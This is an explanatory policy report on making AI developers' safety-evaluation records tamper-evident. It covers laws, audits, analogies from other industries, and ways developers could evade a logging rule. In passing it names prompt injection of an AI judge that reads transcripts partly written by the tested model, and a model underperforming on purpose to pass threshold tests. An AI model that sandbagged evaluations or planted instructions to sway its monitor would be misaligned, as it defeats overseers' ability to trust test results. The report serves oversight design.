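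A random draw exposes few secrets from the routine records, but the first group contains the most sensitive material, and the auditor opens all of it. If the developer salts each field separately, it can show the score, the grader version and the approval while keeping the exercises closed. Re-execution can take place in a TEE or in an isolated room at the developer's site that releases only a verdict. In Cankaya's tests, the content of other requests in the same batch never affected the result, so an auditor would need to know how many there were but not what they said. (Karvonen and colleagues caution that in mixture-of-experts models, other requests can affect how the model processes a token.)

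The room needs two precautions from Cankaya's draft. The machine that repeats the computation should not receive the claimed answer, because a compromised machine could copy it. The two sides should also limit how many technical faults they tolerate, because a checker's machine could leak one bit of a secret with each deliberate failure.

Opening a path reveals weights and intermediate values. To avoid this, Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving in zero knowledge that the path is correct, which should take much less work than proving the whole computation.

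Someone still has to judge what the transcripts mean, and another AI model could do this inside the room. Cankaya mentions the Agentic Witnessing protocol, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in a file it reads. That is a particular concern here because C wrote much of the transcripts.

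## What laws and developers' commitments ask of safety records

A random audit can examine only records that the developer has made, kept and committed to beforehand. By December 2026, the EU and California required developers of the largest models to document some of what they do, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These rules mostly cover published policies, summaries of test results and incident reports. The US laws allow developers to keep the test results themselves in a database they can edit.

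### Records of use and records of testing

When lawmakers write about AI logs, they often mean records of a system in use. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically while they run, and the companies responsible will have to keep these logs for at least six months. An investigator could use such a log to find out why the software rejected someone. It would not contain a model's score on evaluation E or the name of the officer who approved release. The Act's logging article also does not require hashes, signatures or an outside copy.

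*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, also mainly covers records of use, such as what an agent did and whose permissions it used. One system it describes, AuditableLLM, is closer to a developer's safety records because it adds an entry to a hash chain whenever somebody fine-tunes a model or makes it unlearn something. A checker could then see that C had changed since its test.

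### What developers must keep

For general-purpose models, the EU has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, compare the code with California's SB 53. Both cover developers' own tests and decisions, as do the newer laws in New York and Illinois:

| Rule | Records to keep | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check |
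|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Incident documentation, at least 5 years | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | External evaluators for most new models |
| California, SB 53 | Unredacted originals of published documents, 5 years | 15 days | No audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, and audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus 5 years | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 |

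The code probably calls for records beyond incident files. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, commits a developer to keeping detailed records throughout a model's life.

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

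A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. If the developer publishes a report on C with the score blacked out, it has to keep the score, but this section does not require it to keep the 200 transcripts behind the score, because they were never part of the published document.

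New York nearly adopted a stronger record-keeping rule. The bill that its legislature passed in 2025 told developers to record the specific tests they used and the results, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor then negotiated changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The transparency and reporting sections of the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include California's five-year rule for redacted information but no duty to keep test records. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, although Kodama and Chen think New York's frameworks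 have to be more detailed.

### Where a tamper-evident log would help anyway

All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer reports that C solved 31 tasks and a whistleblower later says it solved 71, the state would have to show what the developer knew when it published the report. If the developer had logged 71, it could not remove that entry before investigators arrived. If a faulty scoring script produced the 31, the log would help an honest developer show that it believed the number at the time.

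Dates also matter for incident deadlines. In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The evidence of when it learned this is usually in its own files. If outside witnesses countersigned the log every hour, it would be hard for the developer to change the recorded date of an engineer's first alarm from Monday to Thursday.

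A developer can also make its log a legal obligation under existing law. Kodama and Chen explain that in California the commitments in a published framework are binding, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. If the framework promised that an outside party would countersign the record of every threshold evaluation, the state could penalise the developer for skipping a countersignature. The risk of a fine might discourage a cautious legal department from making the promise.

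### The Illinois audit

California also considered requiring third-party audits, but SB 53 does not require them, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Illinois became the first state to do so, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

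The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days.

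The act requires a signature on the audit report but not on the underlying records. An auditor who checks a February release in October 2028 will read whatever the database contains in October, even if someone has changed a figure from 71 to 31 since February.

The act lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, so the auditor may not be able to compare one year's records with the next. A log would get around this restriction. The root of its tree is a 32-byte hash that reveals nothing about salted records, so the auditor could keep it and use it a year later to check that nobody had rewritten the old entries. The developer could refuse to allow this, since the act doesn't give auditors a right to keep a hash. But the auditor has to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, and could say in that part of the report that it had relied on records the developer was able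 to alter.

The act also requires developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A developer could easily include C's weight hash and the position of the result in its log, but isn't required to.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's sales, and the share is far smaller for the largest developers. A company that expected to lose a month's revenue by delaying C might risk the penalty, so the main deterrent would probably have to be damage to its reputation.

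### Four levels of assurance

Of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, which they call AI Assurance Levels, only the upper two use cryptographic methods:

| Level | Evidence from records | What can still escape the auditor | When it might be ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited documents and the company's own statements | Any intentional concealment | Already in use | $300,000–$600,000 |
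| 2 | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic provenance | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware attestation | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million a year |

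The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on significant investment beginning soon. Level 4 would also include unannounced inspections and destructive tests on hardware samples to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and they asked those companies to begin piloting the higher levels.

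An Illinois audit could reach roughly level 2 because its auditor can ask for internal documents and decision records. Auditors at that level still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

Developers can adopt tamper-evident logging before level 4, despite what the table may suggest. Brundage and colleagues want it across a company's whole infrastructure, with formally verified software, which is a very large project. A developer could start with a small project that logs threshold evaluations and release approvals. This would already improve a level 2 audit, because later changes to the records from which the auditor draws its sample would be detectable.

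### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic has made the most specific public promise about internal records. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities. Anthropic plans to use AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It calls this "eyes on everything" and describes it as something it is moving toward, so an outsider could find it hard to tell in January 2027 whether it had met the target.

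According to an update on 19 October, Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, the pieces of text that pass between its machines as a model reads and writes. The update also describes a prototype that runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The signatures have revealed one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

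These are Anthropic's own statements about its internal security measures. Signed traffic protects the company from an intruder or rogue employee who alters a model's answers in transit. It currently proves very little to outsiders, because Anthropic holds the signing keys, runs the checks and reports the results. The update doesn't include the prototype's error rate or the share of traffic the prototype examines.

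An outsider could verify much more if Anthropic recorded a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights in a witnessed log and let the outsider choose which answers to check. FlashProve, the proof system that Anthropic published two weeks later, is one possible way to check them. The centralised records would need similar protection, because keeping everything in one place makes an auditor's work easier but also gives a dishonest administrator a single place to edit. The public version of the goal mentions neither published hashes nor outside witnesses.

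The roadmap shows how much readers have to take on trust. Anthropic lists its changes to the page by date and keeps an archive of earlier goals, which is good practice. In May it moved one deadline from 15 May to 30 September, and in July it corrected the main text, which had given the new date as 15 September. In May it also decided not to set another public goal on data retention, saying that a major internal project on the subject was under way and did not need one. This matters for safety records because nobody can audit a transcript that the company has deleted. Anthropic also redacts parts of the roadmap and shares the full version only with full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

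### Other developers and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the EU code, accepting its rules on evaluation and incident documentation. Meta declined to sign, but Kodama and Chen point out that the AI Act still applies to it, and that companies outside the code may face more requests for information and access. Google DeepMind has taken part in the double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that trial protected the secret test questions and the model's weights, not the company's record of its own decisions.

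On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. The pledge's effect will depend on the terms each company offers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model but got four working days. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 working days are often necessary, and the EU code recommends the same number.

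Evaluators' independence may also be a problem. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Such an arrangement could become an early test of what counts as a "financial interest" under the Illinois act.

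Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois audit only partly meets this demand, because the auditor checks compliance and does not have to test a model. A tamper-evident log would give evaluators with little time some protection. An evaluator given four days could save the log's root hash on the last day and use it months later to check whether the developer had altered the records.

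### Requiring tamper-evidence now or later

The case for requiring tamper-evident logs by law now is that they are inexpensive and cannot protect records retroactively. The software is free, and a busy developer's tree of hashes grows by less than a megabyte a week. If a developer starts its log in July 2028, the hashes can reveal later changes to its records, but not changes someone made in the spring. Each year of delay therefore adds a year of tests and approvals that auditors have to take on trust.

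The argument for waiting is that lawmakers might write the wrong details into law. *AI Identity* found that no single standard for audit logs of AI agents had broad adoption, and TRACE, the newest format for such records, may still change. A law that required one weight hash per model would be a poor fit for a product that routes questions among several models and changes its prompts every week. Companies would fill in the required fields, and auditors might stop asking about anything else. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing in general could become a checkbox exercise.

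Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. By October it had renamed its "provable inference" project "inference verification", because the old name suggested a narrower approach than the company thought necessary. If the developer changed its mind about the method within months, a law requiring the earlier method would have needed an amendment.

These objections are strong against a law that prescribes fields, file formats or a proof system, but much weaker against a duty to give an outside party, at least once a day, a hash that covers whatever safety records the developer keeps. Such a rule would work equally well for scores, transcripts and future kinds of evidence, and the developer could change its formats without asking permission. Financial regulators have faced a similar choice between prescribing a storage technology and prescribing the result.

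A general duty of this kind would need a minimum list of records, because otherwise developers could comply most easily by keeping fewer records. New York's 2025 bill contained the most important item, the specific tests used to assess a model and their results. Restoring that provision and adding a daily hash would burden a developer less than the annual audit that Illinois has enacted.

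## Record-keeping mandates in other industries

Neither the EU nor any of the three US states requires AI developers to make their safety records tamper-evident, so nobody has seen how developers would respond to such a requirement. But truck drivers, stockbrokers and medical researchers have had to keep records that are hard to change afterwards, and there is good evidence of how they responded.

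### Truck drivers' hours

US truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before they have to rest. They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which a driver could falsify by redrawing a line or keeping a second book. A rule published in the Federal Register, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), has required nearly every truck since 18 December 2017 to have a device that connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

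*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examines the effects of the US mandate for electronic logging devices in trucks. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate hardly affected them. The study uses eight of these companies as a comparison group for the smaller ones, with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

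Drivers' recorded hours improved a great deal. Before the mandate, inspectors found deliberate violations, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators (drivers who run their own truck). *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own summary in MHL News, reports that the rate fell to 8.0% in the mandate's first months and to 6.0% after April 2018, when penalties increased. It then levelled off, which the researchers think is because any one driver is seldom inspected, so cheating can still be worthwhile.

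Crashes did not fall. Owner-operators had 11.6% more per week than in the same part of 2017, while the figure for large companies barely changed. The raw count of unsafe-driving violations that inspectors recorded among owner-operators, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 43%, from 248 a week to 356. The published study put the rise at 26% for companies with one truck. Most drivers earn more the further they drive, so a driver who can no longer work a longer day has a reason to drive faster.

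The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on hours. A University of Arkansas press release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, presents the increase as fact, but the study concludes only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to large firms' and may have risen. The data also end less than nine months after the mandate began. The evidence of improved compliance with hours limits includes only violations that inspectors could see, so a driver with a convincing false electronic log would have counted as compliant.

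After a truck hit a slow-moving bus in 2022 and killed three people, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the trucking company had created accounts for drivers who did not exist. When a driver reached the legal limit on driving hours, the truck's electronic logging device could record the rest of the journey under another name. The NTSB then recommended that device makers keep an audit log that includes each driver's login times, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Fatal crash investigation prompts call for stricter ELD regs*.

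Some makers of electronic logging devices helped their customers cheat. In November 2026 the federal trucking regulator removed 121 models from its approved list. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* reports that officials had found drivers could phone a support line and have their driving time erased while they were still on the road. Some companies uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Other logs recorded long journeys in so little time that the trucks would have had to travel at up to 130 miles an hour. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that one of the removed models was back on the list within a week.

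Makers of electronic logging devices for trucks certify their own products, with no independent test. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) adds that a banned model may use the same software as models that are still approved. Trucking companies choose which device to buy, and a company that wants to cheat will look for a maker that allows it. An AI developer that built its own logging system would be both maker and customer.

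People found most of these frauds by comparing the log with other evidence. In a Canadian case that has not yet gone to trial, a police inspector told Truck News that a driver's supposed co-driver had been in another vehicle on a different journey (*Hours-of-service cheating hasn’t disappeared in the ELD era*). A driver who appeared on *60 Minutes* had a recording of a call in which a dispatcher in Serbia offered to "fix your clock", according to FreightWaves' *Legislation targets ‘loophole’ on altering HOS records*.

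Outside witnesses would have helped with only some of this falsification. If each device had sent a hash of its log to an outside witness every hour, erasing the previous day's driving would have left a trace. But the invented co-drivers were false when the device recorded them, so every hash would have verified. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* reports that the American Trucking Associations now wants software to search the logs for impossible distances and out-of-sequence file numbers, and wants the devices to be independently certified.

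### Stockbrokers' messages

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 sets out how stockbrokers must preserve their business records, including messages. For 25 years, it required electronic records to be in a format that can't be overwritten, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). A recordable CD is one example. Brokers got little use from these copies because the systems they actually worked with changed all the time.

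In October 2022 the SEC gave brokers a second option: a system that lets records change, as long as it "permits original records to be re-created if altered, over-written, or erased", as quoted in Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022). Brokers had until May 2023 to comply, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*.

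This rule is a good model for a law on AI safety records because it prescribes a result and lets firms choose the technology. If the developer might be dishonest, an outsider would also need to hold a hash of the original record, to check whether the "original" that the system recreates is the real one. The older version of the rule did require brokers to employ an outside party that could download their records and had promised to give regulators access (Davis Polk, 2022).

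A broker's archive, however well protected, can contain only the messages that reach it. Staff at many firms discussed business by text message on their own phones, and the firms did not keep those messages. Since December 2021, the SEC has charged more than 100 firms over missing records of this kind and collected more than $2 billion in penalties, according to its enforcement results for fiscal year 2024. The firms named in the SEC's announcement *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) admitted "widespread and longstanding" failures.

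Supervisors and senior managers took part in the texting, some of whom would normally have been responsible for stopping it. Convenience may explain much of the texting, but investigators still lack the missing messages they need. The SEC complained that the failures had deprived it of evidence, according to FX News Group's *SEC fines 11 firms more than $88M for recordkeeping failures*.

These figures reflect the SEC's enforcement effort, not how common the practice was or whether the penalties reduced it. No one appears to have compared firms before and after the rule, as Scott and colleagues did for trucking. SEC examiners discovered many of the violations, but some firms reported themselves. In one round of settlements, U.S. Bancorp's investment business paid $8 million, while Huntington, which had reported itself, paid $1.25 million, according to Dodd Frank Update. In January 2025 most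 penalties were between $4 million and $12 million, but a firm that had reported itself paid $600,000, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025). Another firm that reported itself and made substantial efforts to comply paid nothing, according to the SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024).

### Medical trials

Clinical trial registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other things, and researchers who can choose afterwards will usually find something that improved, if only by chance. Under registration, they enter their planned outcomes in a public, dated register before the trial begins, so that anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper. A 1997 US law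 created the best-known register, ClinicalTrials.gov.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

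Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, almost half of these trials might have reported a success.

Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish what caused the drop, so the register may not account for all of it. They did rule out a few explanations, such as a change in how often trials compared a drug with a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

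Another problem is that 12 of the study's 25 registered trials first received funding before 1997, when the register did not yet exist in law. Registration may have fixed those trials' outcome measures before publication, but it cannot have done so before funding. The 8% is also unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 very large trials, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

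Registration has not stopped researchers from switching outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each paper with its pre-trial plan. Under the reporting guidelines they used, researchers may change a plan if the paper discloses the change.

Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes not declared as new. Many of these discrepancies were probably harmless, and the team did not try to judge motives. But an earlier review they cite found that switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials where researchers had checked for this.

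The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. An editor at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, a comparison that had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

The journals could have refused to publish a paper until its authors explained every change, much as a browser rejects a certificate that hasn't been logged. All five were listed as endorsing the guidelines, although the *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to follow them. The public register made it easy to prove the switching, but the people who did so had no power to correct it.

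### How an AI developer differs

Trucking regulators oversee many companies. An early version of the trucking study covered 224,878 of them, according to Overdrive's *Study: Under ELDs, crash rates flat but unsafe driving violations are up*. Only six companies signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026. A regulator could inspect each of these six several times a year, or keep staff there permanently, so an AI developer would have much less reason than a truck driver to hope to avoid inspection.

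With only six developers, it would be harder to tell whether a rule worked. Scott and colleagues could compare thousands of small companies with large ones that the mandate barely affected. No such comparison is possible for the six AI developers, because they are all changing quickly and would all be subject to the same rule. A regulator that wanted to learn from the first few years would have to rely on inspections and case studies.

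Secrecy matters most in the comparison with medicine. The COMPare team could check results against plans without anyone's permission because both were public. A developer has to keep its test exercises and transcripts confidential, but mostly not its plan for a test. Before testing checkpoint C, it could publish the name and version of evaluation E, the threshold of 50, the number of runs and the rule for choosing which score counts. California already requires a public summary of the results, so outsiders could compare that summary with the plan. If the plan specified one run and the summary reported the lowest score of five, a journalist could spot the difference in minutes.

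The other industries also leave more evidence with outsiders. A truck is visible on the road, and a text message leaves a copy on the recipient's phone. When C takes a test, nearly all the evidence is on the developer's own machines, unless it rents machines from a cloud provider. A crash led investigators to the invented drivers, but waiting for an equivalent accident with an AI model could result in far more harm.

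A regulator of AI developers would therefore depend heavily on people inside the company and on the company's willingness to admit a failure, so the SEC's discounts for self-reporting are worth copying. These discounts are attractive because the full penalties are large, averaging roughly $20 million per firm since 2021. The maximum penalties in Illinois are so much smaller that even a complete waiver would give a large developer little financial reason to report itself.

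## Obeying a logging rule while defeating its purpose

Truckers have logged driving hours under invented co-drivers, and brokers have done business over private text messages, while their official records looked complete. Suppose a regulator requires AI developers to enter every safety evaluation and release approval in an append-only log that outside parties countersign. A developer that wants to release a checkpoint despite a bad result could log a false score, but it takes less risk by leaving the result out and logging only true entries.

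### Tests that never reach the log

On 1 March an engineer runs C on the exercises in E from a notebook, and C solves 70. Nobody logs the run, on the grounds that the engineer was only trying something out. That may be true, since engineers routinely try half-finished models and most of the results mean little.

A checker could compare the developer's total computing with its logged runs. This might expose a secretly trained model, but one test uses far too little computing to show up. If C has 300 billion weights and writes 4 million tokens during E, the run takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations. Even at a tenth of the efficiency that chips reach in training, that is only 17 chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the run would use about seven millionths of one day's computing, and no company's accounts are that accurate.

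Matching individual jobs works better. The cluster's scheduler lists every job that loaded C, and the checker asks for each job's log entry. The main drawback is that every notebook session needs an identifier. The method fails if C already runs as an assistant for staff, since an engineer can paste the exercises into it without starting a job. An auditor who holds E could have a program search the assistant's stored prompts for the exercises, though it would miss any that somebody had reworded. Staff would reasonably object to outsiders searching their conversations, so the program should report only matches.

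Sequence numbers take almost no effort to add. If the launcher numbers its runs and the log skips from 412 to 414, the checker can ask about 413. But a run started outside the launcher gets no number, so omitting it from the log leaves no gap.

Outside testers can keep their own evidence, such as the record of each run that SC Media's commentary recommends, and their customers can demand a contractual right to have old runs checked against it. A tester who also received the log's receipt could spot a missing entry, but the contract would have to let the tester report it. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

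### Calling it something else

The developer could also call the run of 1 March "capability research" and argue that only safety evaluations need entries. Some researchers would say this sincerely, because they use the same exercises to study how models work. The rule should therefore require an entry for any run that gives a model exercises from a listed evaluation, whatever the run's purpose. This would add entries, which take little effort to write, and annoy more researchers. A developer could still write close imitations of E, so somebody has to review the list of evaluations every few months.

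Exemptions from approval raise the same problem. In May 2026, a court saw recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the internal safety board. She testified that this was untrue and that the company's top lawyer gave her a different account, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (2026). This is one witness's version in a bitter case, and Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers.

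Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised the launch of some ChatGPT test versions in India without initial safety or board approval. Courthouse News reports that she thought this mattered even if the versions were harmless, because people need to know that a company reliably follows its safety processes.

A developer could take a few minutes to log each exemption the same way it logs an approval, with the clause the exemption relies on and the signature of whoever granted it. With such a record, Murati could have checked for the lawyers' signature instead of comparing two spoken accounts.

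A rule about releases also leaves out models that a developer uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. It also argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The regulator could require a logged approval before a model's first wide internal use, but that would slow the developer's research.

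### People who might notice

Someone who works beside the evaluation team may hear about the 1 March run. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. At $200 an hour, six full-time evaluators would cost about $2.4 million a year.

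Six people can't read everything a frontier developer writes. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

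Employees know more than any visitor, but speaking up can be risky. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports the company's position that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that safety concerns played no part. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, an engineer wondering whether to mention an unlogged run now has a reason to hesitate.

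A law could remove some of that doubt by stating that employees may always tell the auditor or the regulator that a run is missing from the log. Employees would need to give only the date, model and test name, which contain few trade secrets. The regulator would have to investigate some mistaken reports.

### A count that balances

Could the developer prove that nothing is missing by counting? CAP-SRP is a scheme for recording when an AI system refuses a harmful request. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, an individual proposal to the IETF, sets out its central check. The system logs every attempt before it decides whether the request is safe, and later logs exactly one outcome for it, so that

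attempts = refusals + generated answers + errors

For safety evaluations, the equivalent is that starts must equal results plus crashes. Suppose a developer carries out 5,000 runs in a week, including the one in which C solved 70 tasks:

| What the developer does with that run | Starts | Results plus crashes | Does the count balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the start and omits the result | 5,000 | 4,999 | No |
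| Logs nothing | 4,999 | 4,999 | Yes |
| Writes both entries and deletes both before sending them to the log | 4,999 | 4,999 | Yes |
| Logs the run as a crash | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |

The totals also balance if one run has two results and another has none, so a checker must match each result to its start.

*CAP-SRP v0.1.0 Released* (2026), a January press release from VeritasChain Standards Organization, claimed that the check "detects missing or manipulated records within any time window". However, the October revision of the organisation's proposal acknowledges that the check cannot detect an attempt that nobody logged, and that deleting an attempt together with its outcome leaves the count intact. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside the organisation.

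Frequent countersigning guards against deleted pairs. The proposal suggests daily registration for basic use, which leaves a day to delete them, and registration within seconds for high assurance. To detect false crashes, the checker has to read the unfinished transcripts. The count is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and catches careless omissions.

### Trying until the model passes

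Test results vary from run to run, so a developer can get a passing result into the log without falsifying anything, by logging only the runs it likes. Suppose a model solves 55 of the 200 exercises on average. It should fail, because the threshold is 50, but if the exercises are about equally hard for it, it will score below 50 by luck roughly one time in five. A developer that runs the test five times therefore has a 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% chance of at least one pass, and it can log only that run, with a valid signature and a genuine transcript.

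Luck helps much less with a model far above the threshold. A model that averages 70 would score below 50 only about once in 1,000 tries. The greater danger with such a model is that the developer changes the tools or the time limit between tries and logs only the set-up in which the model did worst. The developer could also test five nearly identical checkpoints and release whichever one passed.

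Teams can have honest reasons to discard runs. The first attempts at a new test often fail because a tool is broken, and a log full of such runs would mislead anyone who counted them. But a team under pressure to launch will look harder for faults in a run whose result it dislikes.

A developer can limit this selection by registering its plan before the test, as medical researchers do. The plan should name the checkpoint, the version of E, the tools and time limits, the number of runs, the rule that turns their scores into a pass or a failure, and the faults that would justify discarding a run.

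The choice of rule matters a great deal. The table compares the unsafe model, which passes 20% of single runs, with a safe one that passes 95%, and assumes that runs are independent:

| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five, with the failures unlogged | 67% | Almost always |
| One registered run | 20% | 95% |
| At least three passes in five registered runs | 6% | 99.9% |
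| Five passes in five registered runs | 0.03% | 77% |

Requiring three passes out of five is better than a single run for both models. The test then takes five times as much compute, which is still small next to the compute used to train C. It does not help with a model that underperforms on purpose, because such a model could pass every time.

A dishonest developer could test C in secret first and register the plan only once it knew that C would pass. To prevent this, an outsider can hold the exercises or choose the random seed after registration, but they would then have to take part in every threshold test. The developer could also register five plans and abandon four, so the summary for each release should include the number of plans the developer registered for C and for closely related checkpoints.

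Registration must leave room for exploratory work, because nobody can specify a good test for a danger that nobody has studied. A sensible rule would let researchers explore freely but forbid the developer to cite exploratory results as evidence that a model is safe. Alarming results are harder to handle. If any exploratory score above 50 blocked a release, managers would discourage exploration, because it could block a release but never help justify one. If such a score only triggered a registered retest within a week or two, researchers would have less reason to avoid exploratory work.

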